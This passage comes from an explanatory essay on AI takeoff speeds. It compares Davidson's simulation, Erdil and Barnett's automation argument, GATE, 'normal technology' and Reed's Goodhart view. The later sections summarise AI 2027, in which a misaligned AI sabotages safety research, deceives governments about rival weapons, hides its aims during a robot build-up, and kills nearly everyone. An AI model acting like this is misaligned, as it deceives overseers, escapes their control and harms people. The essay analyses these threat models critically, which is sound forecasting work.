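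Research also faces fewer obstacles once the AI exists. An AI company that uses its own system has no customers to win over and fewer regulations to satisfy. It may prefer to use its best AI to make better AI before it sells anything. Research depends less on physical equipment, too. Davidson guessed that if AI did all cognitive work but nobody added any machines or buildings, world output would rise about sixfold, while chip research would go about 100 times faster.

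By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might be able to do 40% of AI research tasks. Davidson estimated that this would make research about 1.8 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times if AI could do 20% of research tasks. In his simulations, allowing for such a head start shortened the median period from about four years to about three.

### A worked illustration

The following illustration is much simpler than Davidson's simulation. It assumes that human effort alone raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year. When AI does a share *f* of research tasks, progress is 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.25 times at 20%, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. The share rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute and reaches 100% at the end of the gap.

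Under these rules, the time saved depends on the average share of research left to people. If AI starts out doing 20% of the research, people's share falls evenly from 80% to zero and averages 40%, so the period is 40% as long as it would be without AI's help. If AI starts at 40%, the period is 30% as long.

| Size of the gap | No help from AI | AI starts with 20% of research tasks | AI starts with 40% of research tasks |
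|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 4 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 million times | 12 years | 4.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 million times | 16 years | 6.4 years | 4.8 years |

Readers can estimate the time to cross any other gap by allowing two years per order of magnitude and multiplying the total by 0.4 or 0.3. This overestimates the time for small gaps, because a company could also speed up for a while by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated that with this boost, better chips, better algorithms and more spending, developers could cross a 100-fold gap in two or three years without any help from AI. The method also underestimates the time for the last stretch of every gap, since real research would still have to wait for experiments. Epoch AI's *An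 Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the inputs of the full simulation.

### Two clocks

Davidson also measures the time from 20% to 100% for AI research tasks alone. This period is longer, even if research is easier to automate, because it starts earlier and ends at nearly the same time.

In the illustration with a gap of 10,000 times, the period measured for the economy starts when AI can do 40% of research tasks and lasts 2.4 years. The period measured for research starts earlier, when AI can do 20%. Going from 20% to 40% takes another 1.3 orders of magnitude while AI is still only a modest help, which adds about 1.9 years and brings the research period to 4.3 years.

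The simulation results in *Monte Carlo analysis* show the same pattern. The median date for 20% automation is 2036.7 in research and 2038.3 in the economy, so research leads by about 19 months. For 100% automation, the median dates are 2042.9 and 2043.3, and the lead shrinks to about five months.

Davidson's own probabilities, on the assumption that AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2100, are these:

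| Time from 20% to 100% | Counted over the whole economy | Counted over AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months | about 10% | |
| Under one year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under three years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under ten years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson reached these estimates by adjusting the simulation's results by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a period under one year, because AI might improve in a jump that the model can't represent. He also made the period generally about 30% longer, to allow for the time it takes to gather data, bring AI into research and move people to other work. He expected superintelligence within a year of AI being able to do every cognitive task, unless people deliberately slowed down.

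### AI that could do the work and AI that does it

Davidson agreed with the objection that a firm may leave a task to people long after AI could do it. He expected the share of tasks AI could do to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, but he expected the share it was actually used for to take about ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, even if AI did what people wanted. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth noticeably. Workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and many people will dislike letting AI make decisions.

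Davidson expected much shorter delays in adopting AI within AI research than in the rest of the economy. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore supports his claim that research is automated first, but it weakens the idea that AI will be widely deployed before it becomes dangerous. In his simulations, the median doubling time for world output falls from about 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years with five years left and 2.4 years with two left. The simulations assume that firms deploy AI immediately, and Davidson thought the resulting growth was too fast. He thought AI able to kill everyone might arrive before AI actually added $10 trillion a year to the economy. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, excluding AI research.

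He put that chance no higher because he thought AI would need very broad abilities to take over, probably covering more than 70% of cognitive tasks. Companies would be trying to make money from those abilities the whole time. This is a reasonable argument for some deployment before takeover, but for much less than the phrase "20% to 100% automation" suggests.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Research might go only as fast as its slowest task. Davidson's equations allow for this by capping the gain from automation, however many copies of the AI are running. Under his best guess, AI that does 20% of tasks can multiply output by at most about 2, AI that does 50% by at most 8, and AI that does 75% by at most 64. A pessimist could choose much lower caps, and Davidson admitted that the evidence for his was only weakly relevant. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, and some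 training runs take months.

Davidson replies that research depends more on thinking than the rest of the economy does. He imagined making billions of copies of the cleverest researchers and running them at 100 times human speed. He thought they would speed up research enormously but couldn't increase the public's supply of goods nearly as much. This intuition is plausible, but his model depends heavily on it. In Epoch AI's GATE model, chips and robots play a larger part than algorithms, and 80,000 Hours uses that model as its example of a transition that takes 5 to 20 years.

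Software research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency. Davidson estimates that each doubling of effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, barely above that threshold, and his simulations used values from 0.8 to 5. In separate work in March 2025, he estimated that automated research would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year.

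### The training requirement

The length of the period depends most on how much computing power advanced AI is assumed to need, which is also among the least certain inputs. Davidson adapted his figure of 10³⁶ operations from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated this requirement partly by comparison with brains and evolution. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the period shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. The framework also assumes that 2020's methods would have been enough with sufficient computing power, which would be false if advanced AI needs a fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

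The simulation has a stranger weakness in how it treats the easiest tasks. It calculates their requirements from the gap between the requirements for 20% of tasks and for all tasks, using a method that the *Takeoff speeds report* calls "pretty hacky". A wider gap lowers these requirements, even though finding that the hardest tasks are harder is no reason to think the easiest ones are easier. If the requirement for all tasks rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the requirement for 20% stays at 10³², the requirement for 5% falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

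This affects one of Davidson's more surprising conclusions, that full automation comes sooner when the period between 20% and 100% automation is longer. If the requirement for automating all tasks is fixed, a wider gap means useful AI arrives sooner, attracts money and speeds up research. In his model, lengthening the period by two years brings full automation forward by about three. The mechanism makes sense, but the result depends on changing one input at a time. If the period is long because firms find AI hard to use, investment might fall and full automation might come later.

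Another conclusion depends less on exact numbers. The gap can't be larger than the distance AI still has to go, so the easier it is to build AI that can do everything, the shorter the period is likely to be. People who expect superintelligence soon should therefore expect little time for deployment beforehand, even if progress is smooth.

### Inputs that later data have changed

Davidson assumed that the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every two and a half years, which quadruples it in five years. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled every year for five years, a more than 240-fold increase. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second concerns the computing power needed to run AI, and Davidson's concerns the computing power needed to train AI that nobody has yet built. He deliberately chose a rate slower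 than the measured ones for that reason. Even so, the difference is too large for his figure to remain a good central guess.

Investment has also moved sooner than Davidson expected. The median date for wake-up in his simulations is 2036, and his estimates imply that the computing power in the largest training run would initially grow a little over threefold a year after that. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies' total computing power is already growing threefold to fourfold a year, and their revenue fourfold to fivefold.

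Tripling both efficiency and computing power each year multiplies effective compute by nine, or almost one order of magnitude. That is about twice as fast as in the illustration, so it would roughly halve every period in the table. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about four years without help from AI and less than two with it.

This probably exaggerates the change, since companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Early investment also leaves less room for growth after the 20% mark. In 2023 Davidson thought the largest training run could still increase its share of the world's computing power by three or four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would remain by 2030. The spending boom therefore brings both marks closer to the present, but it may also remove one of the main ways the period between them could be very short.

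The marks are still hard to observe, as Davidson acknowledged. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* takes a first step for AI research by listing more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Converting these ratings into a position on Davidson's research clock would also require weighting each task by what companies pay people to do it.

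## Erdil and Barnett: most jobs are automated alongside research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect firms to put AI into ordinary jobs in several disruptive waves, over years or even decades, before AI can take over research completely. This is nearly the reverse of Davidson's model, in which AI takes over AI research before it can do most other work. Erdil and Barnett expect that by the time AI dramatically speeds up science and technology, it will already have displaced workers on a large scale, and the public will have noticed.

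Erdil and Barnett argue that scientific research is worth less than people assume and is harder to automate than it looks. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all presented research as a main way AI would benefit the world.

### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett start their estimate of the value of research from American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that growth came from workers having more machines, buildings and other capital. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

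The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of this to research funded by private firms. The economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that public research causes a quarter of total factor productivity growth, which adds another 0.2 points. Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

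In the American economy, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, which Erdil and Barnett estimate is five times the effect of 10% more research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. An AI able to do any job would therefore create most of its value outside research. Its makers would earn most of their money there too, since much of the benefit of a discovery goes to firms that didn't pay for it.

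We can use these ratios to work out where a very large AI workforce would be most valuable, but not where the first AI workers would be. Suppose there are 20 ordinary workers for every researcher, and that 10% more research raises output by about 1.2%, a fifth as much as 10% more labour would. The table compares putting all the AI workers into research with putting them all into ordinary jobs.

| AI workers for every 100 ordinary workers | Rise in output if all do research | Rise in output if all do ordinary jobs |
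|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 3% |
| 50 | 33% | 28% |
| 100 | 44% | 52% |
| 500 | 74% | 193% |

Researchers are scarce, so adding a small number makes a large difference. Ordinary jobs become the better use of AI labour only when there are about three AI workers for every four people. The calculation leaves out laboratories, chips and the years a discovery takes to pay off, and including them would favour ordinary jobs. Even if research is the best first use of AI labour, it could still provide only a small part of that labour's total value.

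### What a researcher's job requires

Erdil and Barnett argue that research involves much more than abstract reasoning, which makes AI less likely to take it over while shop assistants and estate agents keep their jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that six, such as writing grant applications, needed only reasoning with words, logic or mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six, and the other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as needing physical presence or complex use of a computer.

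An AI that replaced researchers entirely would have to use ordinary software, interpret images as well as text, work with a team and manage a complicated project over a long period. Most other jobs require no more than these skills, and many require fewer. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research.

Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who don't handle tissue samples and do nearly all their work on computers. The argument is also about full automation, but in Davidson's model research speeds up a great deal before full automation.

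The evidence from 2026 goes against the order of automation that Erdil and Barnett predicted. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, while many less demanding jobs remain hard for it. Erdil and Barnett could fairly answer that people still direct the research, so the full automation they were writing about hasn't happened. But they gave no reason to expect AI to get so much further in coding and research than in routine office jobs.

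### Can AI research accelerate by itself?

Even if research in general is a small part of the economy, AI research could be special, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can find even better algorithms. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating if it needed only researchers' effort. They doubt that effort is enough, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter.

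How soon a shortage of chips would stop the loop depends on how well extra researchers can make up for it. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1 or above, more of one input can always compensate for a shortage of the other, though perhaps only in ever larger amounts. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they say, the loop would stop before software became ten times as efficient. At the recent pace, a tenfold gain takes only about two years.

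If researchers and chips start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.7 means unlimited researchers could speed up progress about fivefold with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's best guess was a limit of eightfold when AI does half the research tasks. The two sides therefore disagree less about how severe bottlenecks are than their conclusions suggest. They disagree more about whether to count chips as a bottleneck, which a figure from factories can't resolve. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is low-quality and that AI research might be unusual.

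### Value and order are separate claims

Erdil and Barnett's estimate of what research is worth supports the claim that most of the gains from AI will come from ordinary jobs. Their analysis of what researchers do supports the claim that AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it takes over research. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if AI took over AI research in 2028 and most other work in 2031, ordinary jobs might still provide 95% of the economic gains over the following decade, even though self-improvement came first.

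Only the claim about order bears directly on whether a deployment period comes before self-improvement, but Erdil's expected dates also leave plenty of time for one. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AI to reach the full range of human abilities in 2045 or later.

### GATE: growth through ordinary work

Erdil also started work on an economic model called GATE, to which Barnett contributed, according to Epoch AI's documentation. GATE puts numbers on the idea that AI transforms the economy by doing ordinary work. As the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains, it links computing power, automation and investment in a loop:

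1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute.
2. Part of the effective compute goes into training. Beyond a certain threshold, each tenfold increase lets AI do an equal further share of all tasks, until it can do every one.
3. The rest runs "digital workers". Their number on any task is the computing power assigned to it, divided by the computing power needed to match one human worker.
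4. People and digital workers, together with capital and a fixed input such as land, produce the world's output. Some of that output pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. The planner can invest heavily in AI years before it produces much, because the eventual gains are so large.

GATE combines the amounts of work done on different tasks, Tᵢ, into a total labour input T:

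T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, so a shortage of work on some tasks holds back the total. Its default value is −0.65. The formula shows how much AI could add while people still do many of the tasks. If AI supplies unlimited work on some tasks and people do all the rest, the total labour input can rise at most by these multiples:

| Share of tasks AI does | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they stop working |
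|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |

These limits explain why growth in GATE takes off long before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that with the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks. That exceeds the 19% a year needed to double output in four years, as Christiano's test requires. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70% of tasks.

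Potlogea and Ho don't believe the simulation's default dates. It projects that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and its recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. So they added three obstacles: investors doubt that AI can automate more than 30% of tasks, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% at around full automation.

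GATE is little help in working out the order of events, however. In the first release, firms and governments pay for research into chips and algorithms out of a growing economy, but AI can't automate any research, according to a footnote in the technical paper. Potlogea and Ho add that algorithms could improve explosively in GATE only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. GATE's assumptions rule out a scenario in which an AI company improves its systems in private while the economy stands still.

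The model also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as that is worthwhile, without first spending years reorganising. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* that the model treats software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, even where the work would need a robot. GATE therefore supports the claim about value, by showing that partial automation of ordinary work could transform the economy, but the order in which research and ordinary work are automated is one of its assumptions.

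### Why AI research might go first

Critics of Erdil and Barnett gave several reasons why AI companies might automate AI research before other jobs done on a computer. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them could pay even if the AI was expensive to run. A brilliant researcher can be many times as productive as an average one, so an AI with unusual reasoning ability would be more useful in research than in most jobs. Mistakes matter less in research because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, although testing the bad ones takes time on scarce chips. AI companies also know this job better than any other and have detailed records of how their own staff do it.

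Critics also objected to measuring importance by economic output. A government that automated research into AI, chips and weapons might gain more power than one that automated every shop and office, even if the shops and offices added more to output. Barnett answered that technology also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside research. That is true, but it doesn't address the point about power, which resembles Kokotajlo's objection to the output test.

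AI researcher Daniel Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, its own research. Other abilities matter to it mainly for raising money. Because the companies work constantly on AI research, they use any easy gain as soon as it appears, and progress there is fairly steady. They neglect other work, such as teaching or writing fiction, until further effort on AI research brings little benefit. Then they apply a very capable system to everything else, and people in those jobs experience the change as abrupt. Paleka expects a year or two in which publicly available models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

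In a related note, Paleka distinguishes speeding up researchers from replacing them. An AI that writes code, runs experiments and spots bugs could make a laboratory much faster, even if it could never choose a good research question. This weakens Erdil and Barnett's second premise, because starting a self-improvement phase takes far fewer skills than the very broad set AI may need to replace a researcher.

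Paleka's account fits the uneven progress up to late 2026 better than Erdil and Barnett's does. Still, companies sell AI for many kinds of work, and their need for revenue may stop them from neglecting other jobs for long. The second half of Paleka's forecast, the abrupt automation of everything else, hasn't been tested yet.

### Organisations as the limit

Another argument for a long deployment period doesn't depend on which skills AI acquires first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as other powerful general-purpose technologies have, not because they expect its effects to be minor.

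They divide that spread into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in a set of slides. Researchers first develop a method, such as large language models. Developers then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users find uses for the product, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. Safety concerns slow adoption further where a mistake could kill someone.

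In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They also reject the idea that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the AI system, and that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

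In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces speed limits. The state of AI in 2026 doesn't fully fit either side's view. Adoption outside software is slow and patchy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but AI companies adopted AI for their own programming very quickly, as Davidson had expected.

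Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a gap when applied to takeover. They hold that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but a company that uses AI for its own research is also deploying it. Slow adoption elsewhere would give some protection by keeping AI out of hospitals and power stations for a while, but it wouldn't slow the research.

### Abilities that AI can learn only from use

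In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that superintelligence itself depends on deployment. He accepts that AI companies may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce an AI superior to people at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests but only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

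Reed starts by observing that AI systems get good at what they practise. Much of their recent progress has come from training environments that engineers build one at a time, and correcting a single weakness can take a week. Coding suits this method because the code is both the work and a written record of it. For most other tasks, AI companies have only descriptions and advice. Millions of pages discuss how to negotiate or run a company, but hardly any record each step someone took and the result. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

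Reed sees limits to two obvious ways around the problem, learning more from less data and simulating the missing experience. He argues that more efficient learning doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulations have to be checked against reality, and even in software the checks can be misleading. For example, on SWE-bench, a test that has AI fix problems in real programs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. For many tasks, he adds, the information doesn't exist until people act, so a simulation can't include things like what customers will want from a product they haven't yet seen.

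A self-improving AI might instead invent a method for learning on the job and become expert soon after deployment. Reed doubts that it could tell good learning methods from bad ones without testing them on varied real problems. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a method developed on software and science might work well enough elsewhere, and thousands of copies of the AI could pool what they learned. Real use might still be necessary, but it could add months instead of decades.

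The AI systems of 2026 are much better at coding and AI research than at work that leaves no complete record, which fits Reed's description. It also fits Paleka's explanation that companies put their effort into AI research first. If Paleka is right, a serious effort by companies on other jobs should bring rapid progress there, even without much new data from customers. Under Reed's account, that progress should be fastest where firms have let AI do the work and shared the results.

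Reed's order of events also differs from the one Erdil and Barnett predict. In Reed's, narrow capabilities could accelerate first, inside an AI company, and broad ones would follow only as firms put AI to work. Deployment would then come after AI research had begun to speed itself up but before superintelligence. It would give people time to respond only if an AI needed broad abilities to take control. AI can practise some skills, including writing software and breaking into computers, entirely inside a data centre.

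## AI 2027: self-improvement inside one company, wide release later

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive and what could follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two other researchers, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. It releases that system to the public in mid-2028.

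*AI 2027* treats 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to reach this level, though the median forecasts behind it were later. It has two endings, which split in October 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on despite signs that its AI is working against it, and the AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows down long enough to switch to a safer design. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending, and a 2026 scenario by the same team, *AI 2040*, describes what they would prefer.

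### What OpenBrain uses and what it sells

In mid-2025, companies sell AI agents as personal assistants that can order food or add up a spreadsheet, and customers find them unreliable. Coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers days of work. By the end of the year, OpenBrain is selling a model called Agent-0 and has trained another for its own use, Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research.

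The table shows how the two sides of the business develop. A research speed-up of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date | Best model inside OpenBrain | Research speed-up | Best model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | not given | Agent-0 |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
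| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 | not given | Agent-5 |

In AI 2027, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from extra chips. The chips keep arriving at the usual rate, so the tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in June 2027 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

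In the first half of 2027, OpenBrain's customers get nothing better than Agent-1. Over the same six months, the company makes algorithmic progress that would have taken its human researchers roughly two to three years. By March it is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which write as much code as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research still goes only four times as fast, because someone has to choose the experiments and wait for them to run.

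Workers outside the company feel the effects mainly after two releases. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-3 and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Firms almost stop hiring programmers, and startups set out to automate nearly every white-collar profession. Superintelligence arrives five months later. The deployment period in the scenario therefore lasts about a year and a half, and AI changes programming far more than other work during it.

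### Why OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself

OpenBrain wants to stay ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, and its managers believe that automating research is the fastest way to do it. They can also cite safety as a reason to withhold Agent-2, because their safety team finds that the model could probably hack into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection. AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when it describes the decision, and adds that OpenBrain really wants to concentrate on its own research. Officials also have a reason to welcome secrecy, because an unreleased model can't yet put anyone out of work.

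Sales still matter to OpenBrain, which earns $35 billion in 2026, almost as much as the $40 billion it spends on computing power. But the company releases a better model only when competitors are catching up. It releases Agent-1 after rival products match Agent-0, and Agent-3-mini after rivals release systems close to Agent-2.

The long gap between internal and public models therefore depends on OpenBrain's lead. Lifland agreed in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a closer race would probably shorten the gap. Work on AI 2027 started in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. By the time it was published, the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. A closer race would not necessarily change the order of events, since each company would have even more reason to automate its research. But customers would get each generation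 of AI sooner, perhaps only weeks after the company's own staff.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander explains why *AI 2027* predicts that research will advance faster than the economy. Sceptics point to bottlenecks on AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, and on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, and the proceeds fund the next improvement, so the process takes decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first bottleneck because smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Erdil and Barnett dispute this claim in their argument about experiments.

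Real companies may also give customers higher priority than OpenBrain does. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, reviewed the evidence six months after publication. It found that only Anthropic was concentrating strongly on coding agents for its own research, while the other companies favoured consumer products, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*.

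### Why the AI builds an economy before it removes people

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those the company tried to give it. It doesn't try to escape. Lifland explains that the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the AIs still inside them, and someone might catch it. If it stays, the company will let it design the next model, and powerful people will come to rely on its advice.

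OpenBrain's researchers and weaker models find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, military leaders and members of Congress. AI 2027 says this is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The public gets Agent-5 about six months later, so people lose control before AI has transformed the economy.

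Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup in December, but people could still switch it off. It also depends on them to run power stations and make chips, so it needs an industrial base of its own. It gets one by persuading American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and most regulations don't apply. At first people do the building, following detailed instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

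AI 2027 notes that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and assumes that a robot economy could copy itself about as fast. In its scenario, the economic growth rate rises about 30-fold within a few years. Starting from 3% a year, that would bring growth to nearly 100% a year, so the economy would roughly double annually.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a successor, which both governments believe serves humanity. People still hold jobs in name only or live on a generous basic income. The merged AI waits until mid-2030, when its factories need the land that people occupy, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

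The interviewer asked Lifland why a superintelligence would wait more than two years. He replied that it loses very little by waiting, since it already controls humans, and that it wants to be extremely sure it can survive without them. He admitted that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also found it odd that an AI would be so confident people won't regain control but still unsure it can manage without them. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50%, because it would give up little by keeping people alive.

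AI 2027 explains better than Bostrom did why an AI would want mass deployment. Bostrom's AI could get by with a mail-order laboratory and one gullible helper, but an AI that means to outlive humanity needs mines, power stations and chip factories that run without people. But the long wait also makes the takeover harder to believe. For two and a half years, the AI must hide its aims from everyone who could act against it, after weaker models had already caught its predecessor. AI 2027 assumes that by then it has captured the institutions that would respond. If it hasn't, the robot build-up gives people time to discover the plot and something highly visible to shut down.

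During the build-up in the story, public trust in the AI instead grows with each week that passes without a disaster, and people ridicule the researchers who predicted one. As Bostrom warned, a long record of safe deployment is no evidence here that the AI is safe.

### The takeoff forecast

A separate paper backs up the pace of the story between March and December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the period with four milestones:

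- A *superhuman coder* can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at it than the best human.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

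For each gap, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would take to cross it with no help from AI and no new chips. It then estimates how much AI would speed them up and combines the two estimates in a simulation.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Simulated time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | about 4 months |
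| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

Four years of human work would take almost ten months at five times normal speed and two months at 25 times. In the simulation, the speed rises gradually from five to 25 times normal, so the work takes about four months.

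The four-year figure is based on what a superhuman coder might still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing, in which case the gap would be zero. Otherwise, engineers might need new training exercises (about two years), new exercises that also require much more computing power (about five years), or a scientific advance (also about five years).

AI 2027 derives the next gap from assumptions about how research effort turns into skill. If the field needs ten years of research to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher and five more to match its best, total effort grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. AI 2027 defines a superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, counted in doublings of skill. Effort must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which makes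 the gap 19 years. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the gap would be 60 years.

The evidence for the speed-ups is weaker. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied together the effects of all the ways it might help and got a speed-up of 417 times, which they thought too high. They then tried two methods based on surveys, got 26 and 24, and settled on 25. One method used two informal polls, one of six safety researchers and one on Twitter. The other used interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies. Both methods include the same guess that making every researcher as good as the best would multiply progress by 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

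AI 2027 gives an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for how long the last milestone would take with only human researchers. Assuming superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, its range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, with a median of April 2028. The forecast is good evidence that a takeoff within a year is hard to rule out, but it does little to show that one is likely.

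In the calculation, the company buys no more chips and progress comes only from better software, so it makes no difference whether anyone outside the company uses AI. This simplification leaves out one of the main ways deployment could affect self-improvement, which is by paying for hardware.

### Three revisions

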